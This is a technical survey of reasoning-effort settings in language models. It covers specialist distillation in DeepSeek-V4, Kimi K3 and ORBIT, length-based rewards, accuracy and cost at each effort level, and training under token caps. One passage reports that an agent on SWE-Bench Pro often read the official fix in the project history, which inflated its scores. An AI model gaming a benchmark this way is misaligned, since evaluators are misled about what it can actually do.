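DeepSeek chose the exact calculation for its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), scoring single tokens saves resources but often makes training unstable. The exact calculation requires a probability for each of more than 100,000 vocabulary entries at every position, or over 2 billion numbers for a 20,000-token response. Instead of storing these probabilities, DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal state and reconstructs them from it during training.

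V4 has three modes: Think High, Think Max, and Non-think, which answers without a reasoning trace. DeepSeek trained specialist models for them with SFT followed by GRPO, giving each mode its own length penalty and context window. Raschka explains that Think Max has a longer window and a smaller penalty than Think High, and that DeepSeek has not published the penalty formula. Think Max also has a special instruction in its system prompt that asks the model, among other things, to test its logic against edge cases and write out every rejected hypothesis.

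More than ten teachers contributed to the final model, including specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming. DeepSeek gives the objective as a weighted sum:

loss = Σ wᵢ × divergence(student, teacher i)

The weight wᵢ reflects the importance of teacher i. *DeepSeek-V4* says that the student learns from the teacher relevant to the task, such as the mathematics teacher for a mathematics problem. As Raschka points out, the paper does not explain how the mode specialists relate to the subject specialists, so outsiders cannot tell which teacher scored the student on, for example, a mathematics problem in Think Max.

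The report also describes how training can accidentally shorten responses. DeepSeek's computing cluster can interrupt a task at any time, and longer responses are more likely to be interrupted. If each 10,000 tokens carried a 10% risk of interruption, 90% of 10,000-token responses would finish uninterrupted, but only 59% of 50,000-token responses would. Restarting interrupted responses from the beginning would skew the training data toward short responses, which would matter most in a mode meant to think for a long time. To avoid this, DeepSeek saves each token as the model writes it and resumes interrupted responses from the last saved token.

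### Kimi K3's nine specialists

*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot that learned low, high and max effort levels in three domains. Raschka's survey lists the domains as general tasks, general agents and coding agents. Each domain has one specialist per effort level, for a total of nine specialists.

Moonshot estimates a token budget for each training problem. It trains the max specialist with a fairly generous budget, then lowers the budget to train the high and low specialists. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct response within the budget scores +1 and a wrong one scores 0. Any response that exceeds the budget scores −1, even if its answer is correct.

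The table shows this rule applied to four responses with a budget of 8,000 tokens, and compares it with a gradual penalty of 0.03 per 1,000 tokens. The advantages are calculated assuming that training subtracts the average reward of the four responses, as in GRPO.

| Response | Reward with budget | Advantage | Reward with gradual penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | +1 | +1.25 | 0.82 | +0.54 |
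| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | 0 | +0.25 | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Correct, 8,100 tokens | −1 | −0.75 | 0.76 | +0.48 |
| Wrong, 12,000 tokens | −1 | −0.75 | −0.36 | −0.64 |

Under Moonshot's rule, training discourages the correct response that ran over by 100 tokens and reinforces the short wrong one. The gradual penalty favors both correct responses almost equally. However, Moonshot's rule doesn't reward shortening a response that is already within the budget. A correct answer scores +1 whether it uses 500 tokens or 7,900, so training doesn't discourage useful checks that fit within the budget.

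The rule also makes it risky to continue near the limit. Suppose the model could stop now and be right with probability g, or continue and finish correctly in time with probability q, but otherwise exceed the budget. Continuing has an expected reward of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so it pays only if

q > (1 + g) / 2

Continuing is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of success, even when a guess now would certainly be wrong. The model probably learns to leave a safety margin, especially since the prompt states only an effort level and not the problem's budget. This should improve adherence but cause some wrong answers on problems that need slightly more thought. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash limits that risk with a penalty that rises gradually to a maximum.

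According to the newsletter arxiviq, in *Kimi K3*, Moonshot combined the nine specialists by choosing a teacher for each task based on its domain and effort level. A coding task at low effort, for example, gets its scores from the low-effort coding specialist. Moonshot scores only the tokens the student wrote and limits how large each score can be, which reduces the noise. With a limit of 2 in either direction, the −2.48 in the earlier example would become −2.

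### ORBIT's four stages

In ORBIT, published in January 2026, Liang and colleagues trained three small reasoning models on mathematics problems and gave each four modes: Low, Mid, High and Xhigh. The system prompts for these modes extend the three that Yang, Ma and colleagues wrote for low, medium and high effort.

The reward has no length penalty. A response scores 1 if it reaches the correct answer within the context window and 0 otherwise. The average reward on a problem is therefore

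share of responses that finish × accuracy of the responses that finish

With a small window, a model can raise its average score just by writing shorter responses, because more of them finish. If 60% of responses finish and 90% of those are correct, the average is 54%. Raising the share that finish to 80% brings the average to 72%, even if the accuracy of finished responses stays at 90%.

Training starts with the largest window so that the model can first reach its best accuracy. The window shrinks from 32K tokens to 16K, 8K and 4K for two of the models, and from 16K to 2K for the smallest. Liang and colleagues save the model at the end of each stage as the specialist for one mode, starting with Xhigh and ending with Low.

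They halve the window each time because sudden cuts can make training unstable. If very few correct responses fit, the reward becomes noisy, and the model may retreat to trivially short answers. Their argument assumes that the share of responses longer than a window L follows a power law:

share longer than L = C × L^(−α)

Halving L multiplies this share by 2^α, whatever the current window, so with α = 1 the share doubles at every stage. Cutting the window from 32K to 4K in three steps of the same number of tokens would instead multiply the share by 1.4, 1.7 and 3.3, so the last step would be much harsher than the first.

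Liang and colleagues create the student by averaging the weights of the four specialists and then applying on-policy distillation. The averaged model starts closer to the specialists' behavior than the last specialist in the chain does, and reaches a lower distillation loss. Distillation takes about 30 steps with 1,024 responses each.

The results on AIME 2025 are averages over 32 attempts per problem. Each cell gives accuracy, then mean tokens:

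| Version | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | OpenMath-Nemotron-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.8%, 18.5k | 77.1%, 18.3k | 59.9%, 13.7k |
| Low specialist | 19.0%, 2.0k | 54.3%, 5.5k | 33.1%, 4.5k |
| Student in Low | 21.1%, 2.3k | 46.8%, 3.8k | 36.5%, 5.7k |
| Mid specialist | 26.4%, 4.5k | 57.7%, 6.4k | 44.5%, 7.6k |
| Student in Mid | 26.0%, 4.9k | 61.0%, 7.5k | 45.2%, 8.3k |
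| High specialist | 29.8%, 6.7k | 69.1%, 10.6k | 62.1%, 12.9k |
| Student in High | 30.2%, 7.4k | 69.2%, 11.0k | 57.1%, 11.6k |
| Xhigh specialist | 32.9%, 11.0k | 78.2%, 19.0k | 65.1%, 14.9k |
| Student in Xhigh | 31.1%, 7.8k | 78.2%, 17.4k | 57.8%, 12.1k |

All three students have four modes in the right order. The system prompts alone could not have produced this. When Liang and colleagues used the same prompts with the untrained Qwen model, it averaged 17.1k tokens in Low and 21.9k in Xhigh, and its accuracy stayed between 77.0% and 79.1%.

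How much accuracy Low mode loses depends heavily on the starting model. The 1.5B student lost only 1.7 percentage points while using 88% fewer tokens than the original, whereas the Qwen student lost 30.3 points while using 79% fewer. The smaller model, like SABER's starting models, had learned to reason only by imitation, so it had more to gain from reinforcement learning than the Qwen model, which was already much stronger on AIME.

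The modes also worked on science questions, although all the training problems were mathematical. On GPQA Diamond, the Qwen student scored 60.5% with 2.0k tokens in Low and 69.5% with 8.4k in Xhigh, compared with 66.1% with 8.8k before training. Liang and colleagues also counted different kinds of reasoning steps on MATH500. Deduction steps increased steadily with each higher mode and self-reflection increased much faster, while the amount of text extracting information from the problem stayed the same.

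Distillation did not always preserve the specialists' behavior. The Qwen student matched its Xhigh specialist on AIME 2025 with slightly fewer tokens, but the 7B student scored 7.3 points below its Xhigh specialist and 2.1 points below the original model. The 7B specialists ranged from 4.5k to 14.9k tokens across modes, while their student ranged from 5.7k to 12.1k. The 1.5B student's range narrowed too. Starting the student from an average of the four specialists may contribute to the narrowing, but Liang and colleagues do not test that explanation. Separate training keeps the modes from interfering with each other during reinforcement learning, but they can still interfere when one model has to reproduce them all.

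### Specialists compared with joint training

Liang and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on all four modes at once. Each problem appeared under all four system prompts, and each prompt had its own context window. To keep the comparison fair, they started joint training from the model that had completed the 32K stage and compared the two methods at equal numbers of training tokens.

Joint training failed to keep the modes distinct, and Mid, High and Xhigh became nearly identical on AIME 2024. Liang and colleagues give two reasons. First, responses cut off by the small windows dominated training, which pushed the shared weights toward brevity. Second, a response in a higher mode can be as short as one in a lower mode and still satisfy its larger limit. The reward favors using the extra room only on problems that the model cannot solve without it.

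This is direct evidence of interference, but it comes from one model with 4 billion parameters and a reward based only on cut-offs. The model also had no prior SFT on labeled examples, a step that protected high mode in ThinkDial. L1 learned many lengths in one run with a reward that penalized responses that were too short or too long. Joint training can therefore work if the reward or the earlier training discourages shortening the longer modes.

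A second experiment suggests that the separate training matters more than the on-policy part of the distillation. Liang and colleagues replaced on-policy distillation with training on responses the specialists had written in advance, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was only slightly lower. They attribute the small gap to the models being closely related, since all the specialists came from one chain of training on the same data. The gap could be larger for a student with less closely related teachers.

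The companies provide less evidence. DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model with distillation, which *DeepSeek-V4* says largely avoids the losses that mixed training and weight averaging often cause. Its description of the method includes no experiment comparing separately trained modes with jointly trained ones. Neither Raschka's nor arxiviq's account of Kimi K3 mentions such a comparison. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) cites conflicts between tasks as the reason for training separate reasoning and agent specialists, but that argument concerns kinds of work rather than amounts of thinking. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek moved effort control into a single model's reinforcement learning, again without publishing a comparison with separate specialists.

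### The price of separate training

Each specialist needs its own reinforcement learning, and the number of specialists grows quickly when developers combine modes with domains. A fourth mode for Kimi K3 would require three more specialists. According to *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), distillation then requires new rollouts, a pass through the teacher and further training steps for every teacher. With models as large as V4, loading the teachers is also a problem. DeepSeek keeps their weights in central storage and sorts the training examples by teacher, so it loads each teacher's output layer only once per batch.

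Developers can reduce the training required by using stages of one training run as teachers. ORBIT's later specialists are trained starting from the earlier ones. GLM-5's training also ends with on-policy distillation from checkpoints of its earlier stages, which, according to Raschka, helps the model recover abilities that weakened during training.

Averaging or adding the specialists' weights would take less compute than distillation but would be less reliable. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* reports that adding the weight changes of a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist produced a 7B model that scored below the mathematics specialist on AIME 2025. This may be why Liang and colleagues use averaging only as a starting point.

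The teachers also limit what the student can learn. When distillation scores only agreement with the specialist, the student becomes less likely to take correct steps that the specialist rarely takes and more likely to repeat the specialist's mistakes. If a low-mode specialist stops reasoning too early on hard problems, the student will learn to do the same. The student sometimes scores higher than its teacher, as in the Qwen model's Mid mode, but it used about 1,100 more tokens there. Liang and colleagues note that rewarding correct answers during distillation would give the student a way to improve on its teachers, but developers would again have to balance accuracy against length in every mode.

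## How much accuracy shorter reasoning costs

At its lowest effort setting, a model may lose more than half of its correct answers or almost none. The loss is largest on problems that the model can solve with long thinking but not reliably with short thinking. It is small on problems that the model nearly always solves and on those it fails however long it thinks.

### gpt-oss at low, medium and high

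Switching from high to low reasoning mode lowers accuracy on AIME 2025 by 42.1 percentage points for the larger gpt-oss model and 54.6 for the smaller one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists accuracy in all three modes. In the table below, MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and HealthBench scores realistic conversations about health.

| Test | 120b, high | 120b, medium | 120b, low | 20b, high | 20b, medium | 20b, low |
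|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 95.8% | 80.4% | 56.3% | 92.1% | 80.0% | 42.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 92.5% | 80.0% | 50.4% | 91.7% | 72.1% | 37.1% |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 97.9% | 91.6% | 72.9% | 98.7% | 90.4% | 57.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.1% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 71.5% | 66.0% | 56.8% |
| MMLU | 90.0% | 88.0% | 85.9% | 85.3% | 84.0% | 80.4% |
| HealthBench | 57.6 | 55.9 | 53.0 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

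The same switch lowers accuracy by 13 to 15 points on GPQA Diamond but by only 4 to 5 on MMLU, where accuracy depends largely on whether the model has learned a fact. On AIME, most of the loss occurs between medium and low. The larger model's score on AIME 2025 drops 12.5 points from high to medium and another 29.6 from medium to low.

OpenAI shows the token use of each mode only on a graph. On most tasks, accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of response length. Each doubling of the length therefore adds a similar number of points, and each further point takes more extra tokens than the last. OpenAI attributes the models' strength in mathematics to their effective use of very long traces.

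Tools recover some of the accuracy lost to shorter thinking. On AIME 2025, they raise the larger model's score by 22.5 points in low mode but only 5.4 in high mode, which narrows the gap between the modes from 42.1 points to 25.0. A short program can replace a long calculation, so the model needs fewer thinking tokens to reach the answer.

### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100

DeepSeek tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with a finer scale of effort settings. Its average score over eight reasoning tests was 67.1% at effort 25 and 76.3% at effort 100, where its responses were about 2.5 times as long. The average gain was 9.2 points, but it varied widely between tests.

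On MathArena Apex 2025, the hardest set of competition problems among the eight, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. The gain was 11.5 points on the related Apex 2025 Shortlist, but only 2.6 on LiveCodeBench and 1.3 on GPQA Diamond. MathArena Apex 2025 accounts for more than half of the total gain across the eight sets, and without it the average gain would fall from 9.2 points to about 4.8.

The model solved every AIME 2026 problem at effort 100, so the test is now fairly easy for it. Its AIME accuracy at effort 25 was at least 81%, because scores on AIME and the three remaining tests rose by only about 18 points combined, and none of the eight scores fell. Responses were still 2.0 to 3.1 times as long at effort 100 on every test, including those where accuracy barely improved.

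DeepSeek also reports that settings between 60 and 80 recover most of the top setting's accuracy with less than half of its tokens. The return on extra tokens must therefore fall steeply along the scale. Suppose that responses average 10,000 tokens at effort 100, which puts them at about 4,000 at effort 25, and that a middle setting uses 5,000. Even if the middle setting brings only half of the 9.2 points, the two stretches compare as follows:

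| Stretch of the scale | Extra tokens | Accuracy gained | Gain per extra 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort 25 to the middle setting | 1,000 | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| The middle setting to effort 100 | 5,000 | 4.6 points | 0.9 points |

The lengths are illustrative, but the five-to-one ratio follows from DeepSeek's description and the assumption about the middle setting. On Apex, the measured gain over the whole scale was 40.3 points for 57,000 extra tokens, or 0.7 points per thousand tokens.

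At efforts 60 to 80, DeepSeek measured less than half the maximum length, whereas a straight line between the two ends would give 68% to 84%. The straight-line relationship between effort and length that DeepSeek derived from its reward therefore doesn't fit in this range. Most of the added length comes near the top of the scale, where it improves accuracy least. Customers can avoid that part by choosing the API's "high" setting, which is effort 75. They cannot go below 50, so they never face the full accuracy loss measured at 25.

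### Effort curves for other recent models

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared eight models from mid-2026 at several effort levels. They ran each AIME 2026 problem ten times per level and allowed up to 128,000 output tokens, enough for most long traces to finish. "Top" in the table means xhigh for the three GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not tested at max because of its price, and max for the other four.

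| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.0% | – | – | 86.3% | 90.7% |
| Inkling | 25.7% | 77.7% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 65.7% | – | 89.0% | 90.7% |
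| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0% | 96.3% | – | 97.3% | 95.3% |

The first small amount of thinking, at low effort, adds 41.4 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, and going from low to xhigh adds another 3.0. Luna and Terra, the smaller models in the same family, lose 21.0 and 7.3 points when effort drops from xhigh to low, so the strongest of the three benefits least from long thinking on these problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash loses no measurable accuracy at low effort, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 each lose 25.0 points. Part of that difference may be because each company's "low" setting allows a different amount of thinking.

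The contest has only 30 problems, so the scores are quite uncertain. The 95% interval for Luna at low effort runs from 65% to 85%. Small differences, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash's 2-point drop from high to max effort, could easily be due to chance.

The losses were mostly smaller on GPQA Diamond. The six models with scores at both low and top effort on both tests lost an average of 16.3 points on AIME and 9.7 on GPQA. Inkling was the exception, losing 22.6 points on GPQA and 16.6 on AIME.

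Claude Sonnet 5 did better with thinking off than at low effort on both AIME and GPQA. On GPQA, it scored 81.8% with thinking off and 78.8% at low effort. Sun and colleagues turned thinking off by disabling the separate reasoning trace, whereas the low setting keeps the trace available and is meant to shorten everything the model writes, including the answer. With thinking off, the model could probably still write a long solution in its answer.

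At low effort, OpenAI's newest models can do almost no thinking. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests how reliably models handle simple tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort averaged 14 thinking tokens, answered 94.9% of single attempts correctly and got 90.7% of the tasks right on all four attempts. GPT-6.2 Sol used 15 tokens and scored 93.1% on single attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, used 79 tokens and scored 94.0%, so OpenAI cut most of the thinking on such tasks with no clear loss of accuracy.

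### The problems that depend on length

Average scores combine problems where thinking length affects accuracy with many where it does not. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, separated the two by sampling 64 responses to every question in GSM8K and MATH500 from three Qwen3 models. They called a question hard if the model solved it in at most 25% of attempts, easy if it did so in more than 75%, and partially solvable otherwise.

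For each question, they then expressed the length of every response relative to that question's correct responses:

relative length = (length − mean length of correct responses) / standard deviation of those lengths

A value of 0 means the response was as long as the average correct response, and −1 means it was one standard deviation shorter. The team left out questions with fewer than three correct responses because their averages would be unreliable.

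On easy questions, accuracy stayed high at almost every relative length and dipped slightly for the longest responses. On hard questions, it stayed low at every length. Accuracy peaked clearly only on partially solvable questions, at or slightly below the average length of a correct response. Two Gemma 4 models and a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 showed broadly similar but less distinct patterns.

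The published counts of hard and easy questions show how few belong to the sensitive middle group:

| Model | GSM8K: hard | Partial | Easy | MATH500: hard | Partial | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 108 | 82 | 1,129 | 68 | 36 | 396 |
| Qwen3-4B | 102 | 39 | 1,178 | 64 | 20 | 416 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 25 | 1,218 | 52 | 23 | 425 |

For Qwen3-8B, only 1.9% of GSM8K and 4.6% of MATH500 questions are partially solvable. If shorter thinking cut its accuracy on those 23 MATH500 questions from 50% to zero, the overall score would fall by 2.3 points. This helps explain why cutting traces lowers accuracy so little on MATH500 and so much on AIME, and why ThinkDial's low mode did well on GSM8K but poorly on harder tests. A developer who measures an effort setting only on an easy test will conclude that shorter reasoning barely lowers accuracy.

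He, Zhou and colleagues found that natural variation in response length did not help on hard questions, but they compared only responses that one model wrote under one setting, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Thinking three times as long might let a model solve some of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved only a quarter of Apex at effort 25, and tripling its response length raised that share to nearly two thirds.

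A peak in accuracy near the average length does not prove that changing the length would change accuracy. A model that makes an error often backtracks and writes more, so errors can cause longer responses. To test for a causal effect, He, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward of correctness minus length, with length measured as a fraction of the maximum. Responses became shorter at every level of difficulty, and accuracy rose on many questions that the original model had solved 25% to 50% of the time. But this training also rewards correct answers, which can raise accuracy by itself, so the gains do not show that shorter responses helped.

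Their proposed remedy, CARE, lets each question decide whether to reward longer or shorter responses. During training, it sorts a question's 16 rollouts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half:

reward = correctness + d × length / maximum length

The factor d is +1 if the longer half is more accurate, −1 if the shorter half is, and 0 if they tie. Qwen3-4B averaged 52.7% accuracy with 11,078 tokens across MATH500 and three harder contests before training, 54.8% with 7,767 after ordinary GRPO, and 57.4% with 6,907 after CARE. GRPO alone accounts for most of the token savings, probably because training capped responses at 6,144 tokens. The tests capped responses at 16,384 tokens, which hurts the original model most because it averaged about 13,000 tokens on AIME.

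### Paying for effort only when it helps

If most problems do not need long thinking, a user who always selects the top effort level wastes much of what they spend. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The models did not switch to a short solution when a task turned out to be easy.

A model can also fail problems at a higher effort level that it solved at a lower one. When Sun and colleagues raised Inkling from low to medium effort on GPQA, it solved 21 additional questions but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort. The extra thinking may not have caused these failures. In a follow-up on programming tasks with four runs per setting, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

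Sun and colleagues tried starting every task at the lowest effort level above none and repeating it at the highest only if the first answer was wrong. This matched or beat the highest level's success rate for every model and test. The median saving, counting second attempts, was 25.3% on AIME and 41.5% on GPQA. However, the comparison favors this approach because it allows two attempts per problem instead of one and uses the known answers to decide when to retry. The approach suits programming tasks with reliable tests better than questions whose answers nobody can check. Asking the models to choose an effort level from the task description gave no consistent advantage over choosing at random.

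### Two settings stopped at the same point

A lower reasoning setting looks less accurate when every response is allowed to finish, but it can look more accurate under a deadline. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) compared settings after equal numbers of reasoning tokens on GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

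For the two gpt-oss models, one experiment compared completed low- or medium-effort traces with high-effort traces for the same questions, cut to the same length. After each trace was closed, the experiment recorded which option the model rated most probable. The completed traces led to higher accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points. On open-ended math problems from Omni-MATH-2, the advantage was 33.5 to 42.0 points, though with only one run per problem.

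This does not mean that gpt-oss reasons better at low effort. The lower setting determined the stopping point, so its trace had reached a conclusion, while the high-effort trace was often still incomplete. Carlon and colleagues separated the effect of finishing from that of better reasoning by stopping every run at 512 tokens. Cases where only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to its advantage, while cases where neither had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2. Lower effort is therefore the better choice for a user who needs an answer within 512 tokens, but high effort may give a more accurate answer to one who can wait.

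Early answers can also be confidently wrong. The model gave the correct option a probability below 0.0001 in 20.9% to 36.0% of the completed lower-effort runs, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of the high-effort traces that were cut short. Software that relies on the model's stated probabilities to decide when to retry at higher effort would miss many of these errors.

The same study prompted Qwen3-14B, which has no trained effort levels, to reason concisely within a stated token limit. This shortened typical traces by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit had little effect. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median trace on GPQA only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Accuracy was between 0.9 points lower and 2.0 points higher than with ordinary traces stopped at the same point.

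Asking for concise reasoning and an early usable answer worked better. On MMLU-Pro, it raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Some of this gain came from traces that finished sooner, but accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs in which neither trace had finished. The instruction therefore changed the content of the early reasoning as well as its length. At 2,048 tokens, the advantage was only 1.0 point, and that estimate is uncertain.

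### Agents that work over many turns

An agent alternates between thinking and using tools, so an effort setting affects both how many steps it takes and how long it thinks in each one. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 improved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 8.2 points on each of two tests of agents that program or work in a terminal, from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The last increase in effort, to 100, made the runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long but improved scores only marginally.

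The program that supplied the model's tools and managed the conversation mattered about as much. At effort 100, the same model scored between 65.5% and 74.2% on DeepSWE, depending on the program. Output grew with effort in all three programs that DeepSeek tested across the scale, but in most cases accuracy plateaued or dipped along the way. An effort curve measured in one program may not hold in another.

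Higher effort can also change what an agent does. SWE-Bench Pro asks agents to fix problems in real software projects. In its original version, agents can read the project history, which can contain the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, while its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both levels.

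That result comes from 44 tasks with one run each, and other models still scored higher with more effort in the corrected version. Kimi K3 rose from 54.5% at low effort to 70.5% at max, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 56.8% at low to 50.0% at xhigh. Still, the result shows that an effort curve can measure how persistently a model looks for an existing answer rather than how much more effort improves its ability to solve the task.

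Agents can cost more at higher effort even when the result is the same. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, and model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Each call reprocesses the growing history, so input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60. For the same reason, turning thinking off does not always save money. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with thinking off as at low effort, making 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

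On some agent tasks, the effort level makes no consistent difference. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had agents write and repair programs that control a simulated robot arm. On five manipulation tasks, Claude Opus 5's first programs succeeded 57% of the time at low effort, 41% at high and 45% at xhigh. After two rounds of feedback from the simulator, the rates were 74%, 81% and 74%. Most of high effort's final lead came from one task, hanging up a tool. The choice of model mattered more, as Claude Sonnet 5 also started at 45% but reached only 46% after the same feedback. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is interpreting feedback, such as working out which earlier decision caused a failure.

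Other multi-turn tasks do need long thinking. In the team tasks of *Sanzaru*, removing a cap of 4,096 thinking tokens nearly doubled Qwen-3.8-Flash's success rate. The improvement came from better decisions. Wrong actions ended 109 of the 216 capped episodes but at most 36 of the uncapped ones, even though the number of teams that never acted rose from 36 to 51. A cap like this matters only if individual turns are long enough to reach it, so a developer can compare the longest turns with the budget before paying for a larger one.

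### A larger model at low effort or a smaller one at high effort

A user who wants to spend less can lower the reasoning effort or switch to a smaller model. Raschka treats these as two separate controls and points to overlapping cost curves for the GPT-5.6 family, so a smaller model at higher effort can sometimes match a larger one at lower effort. The better choice depends on whether the task needs reasoning or knowledge.

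The smaller gpt-oss model at high effort scores 91.7% on AIME 2025, while the larger one at low effort scores 50.4%. In the same comparison, the smaller model leads by only 4.4 points on GPQA and trails slightly on MMLU. On HealthBench it trails by 42.5 to 53.0, and high effort raises its score by only 2.1 points over low effort. Extra thinking lets a small model carry out longer derivations but cannot supply medical knowledge it never learned.

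The smaller model's advantage on AIME does not necessarily mean it uses less computation. It uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and the larger one 5.1 billion, so each token takes roughly 70% as much computation. At more than 20,000 thinking tokens per problem, it would need about as much computation as the larger model writing 14,000. The larger model at medium effort may use less computation than the smaller one at high effort, but it is also less accurate, scoring 80.0% on AIME 2025.

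In the newer GPT-5.6 family, the larger model at low effort matches or beats the smallest model at xhigh effort on all four tests. The last row uses the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro.

| Test | Luna, low | Luna, xhigh | Sol, low | Sol, xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 75.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 70.8% | 76.4% | 82.0% |
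| SWE-Bench Pro | 47.7% | 56.8% | 59.1% | 59.1% |

Most of Sol's leads over Luna at xhigh are too small to be certain, and Luna is much cheaper per token. Sun and colleagues paid $4.90 for all of Luna's AIME runs, at five effort levels, and $72.40 for the same number of runs with Sol. Sol at low effort could cost less than Luna at xhigh only if the low-effort runs made up less than 7% of Sol's bill. Sol at low effort may still answer sooner, which matters when someone is waiting. Sun and colleagues estimated that the user's waiting time, valued at the average US hourly wage, made up 58% to 98% of the total cost of the agent runs they compared.

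## Budget-trained models compared with unconstrained ones

Whether budget training makes a model less accurate depends on how many tokens the comparison allows. At its highest setting, a budget-trained model usually comes close to the unconstrained model's accuracy if training allowed long responses at that setting. ThinkDial's high mode lost no accuracy on AIME. In ORBIT's Xhigh mode, two of the three students scored higher on AIME 2025 than before training, and the third lost 2.1 percentage points. L1-Exact, which was trained with a context of only 4,000 tokens, lost 15.4 points on AIME 2024.

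Budget-trained models are usually more accurate than unconstrained ones when both get the same small number of tokens. L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than its starting model did under s1's budget forcing, and ThinkDial's low and medium modes had better composite scores on AIME than traces that software cut short.

Neither comparison shows whether a model trained to be brief can still use extra tokens on a hard problem. To find out, researchers have to test it with a much larger token budget than it had in training.

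### Training under a cap and testing far above it

Zavidnyi and colleagues ran this test on three small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. They trained them with GRPO on DeepScaleR, the math problem set that L1 also used. They stopped every rollout at a fixed cap of 4k or 8k tokens for Qwen and 1k or 2k for the other two. A rollout scored 1 if it finished with the right answer and 0 otherwise, so any rollout that hit the cap scored 0. Training lasted at most 300 steps, each with 32 problems and eight rollouts per problem.

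The prompts in these runs contained no budget instruction, so the study measures the effect of a cap alone. The result still matters for budget training because reinforcement learning nearly always caps rollout length, and ORBIT creates its modes by lowering that cap.

Each model answered the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 several times with about 64k tokens available. The researchers then calculated accuracy at smaller budgets by counting only the correct responses that had finished within each budget, so the smaller budgets did not affect what the models wrote.

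The version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with an 8k-token cap beats the original model at small budgets but falls behind at large ones, so a test that stops at 8k tokens shows only the gain. At 8k, with 16 attempts per problem, the trained model scored 50.4% and the original 9.2%. At 16k, the trained model still led by 56.5% to 34.2%, but this was its highest score at any budget. The original model kept improving, to 65.4% at 32k and 78.8% at 64k. If the original's accuracy rises evenly as the budget doubles from 16k to 32k, it overtakes the trained model at about 26k tokens, roughly three times the training cap.

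All three models followed this pattern at both caps. The table gives averages over three training runs per cap, each with a different random seed. The largest budget is 64k tokens for Qwen and 16k for the others, and the crossover points are estimated as above.

| Model and training cap | AIME change at the cap | Estimated crossover | AIME change at the largest budget | Mean tokens there, before and after training |
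|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4k | +34.8 points | 20k | −30.2 points | 27.3k, 5.0k |
| Qwen, 8k | +42.4 | 24k | −24.6 | 27.3k, 6.2k |
| Gemma, 1k | +10.9 | 4k | −24.8 | 6.9k, 1.1k |
| Gemma, 2k | +14.8 | 5k | −20.6 | 6.9k, 1.9k |
| Nemotron, 1k | +23.3 | 3k | −25.4 | 6.1k, 1.0k |
| Nemotron, 2k | +12.6 | 6k | −13.1 | 6.1k, 2.0k |

All 18 runs gained accuracy at low budgets and lost it at high ones. The trained models hardly used the extra tokens, and their average responses stayed near or below the cap. In every row, the original model overtakes the trained one at a budget below the original's average response length. A user who can let the original model finish will therefore usually get better AIME answers from it.

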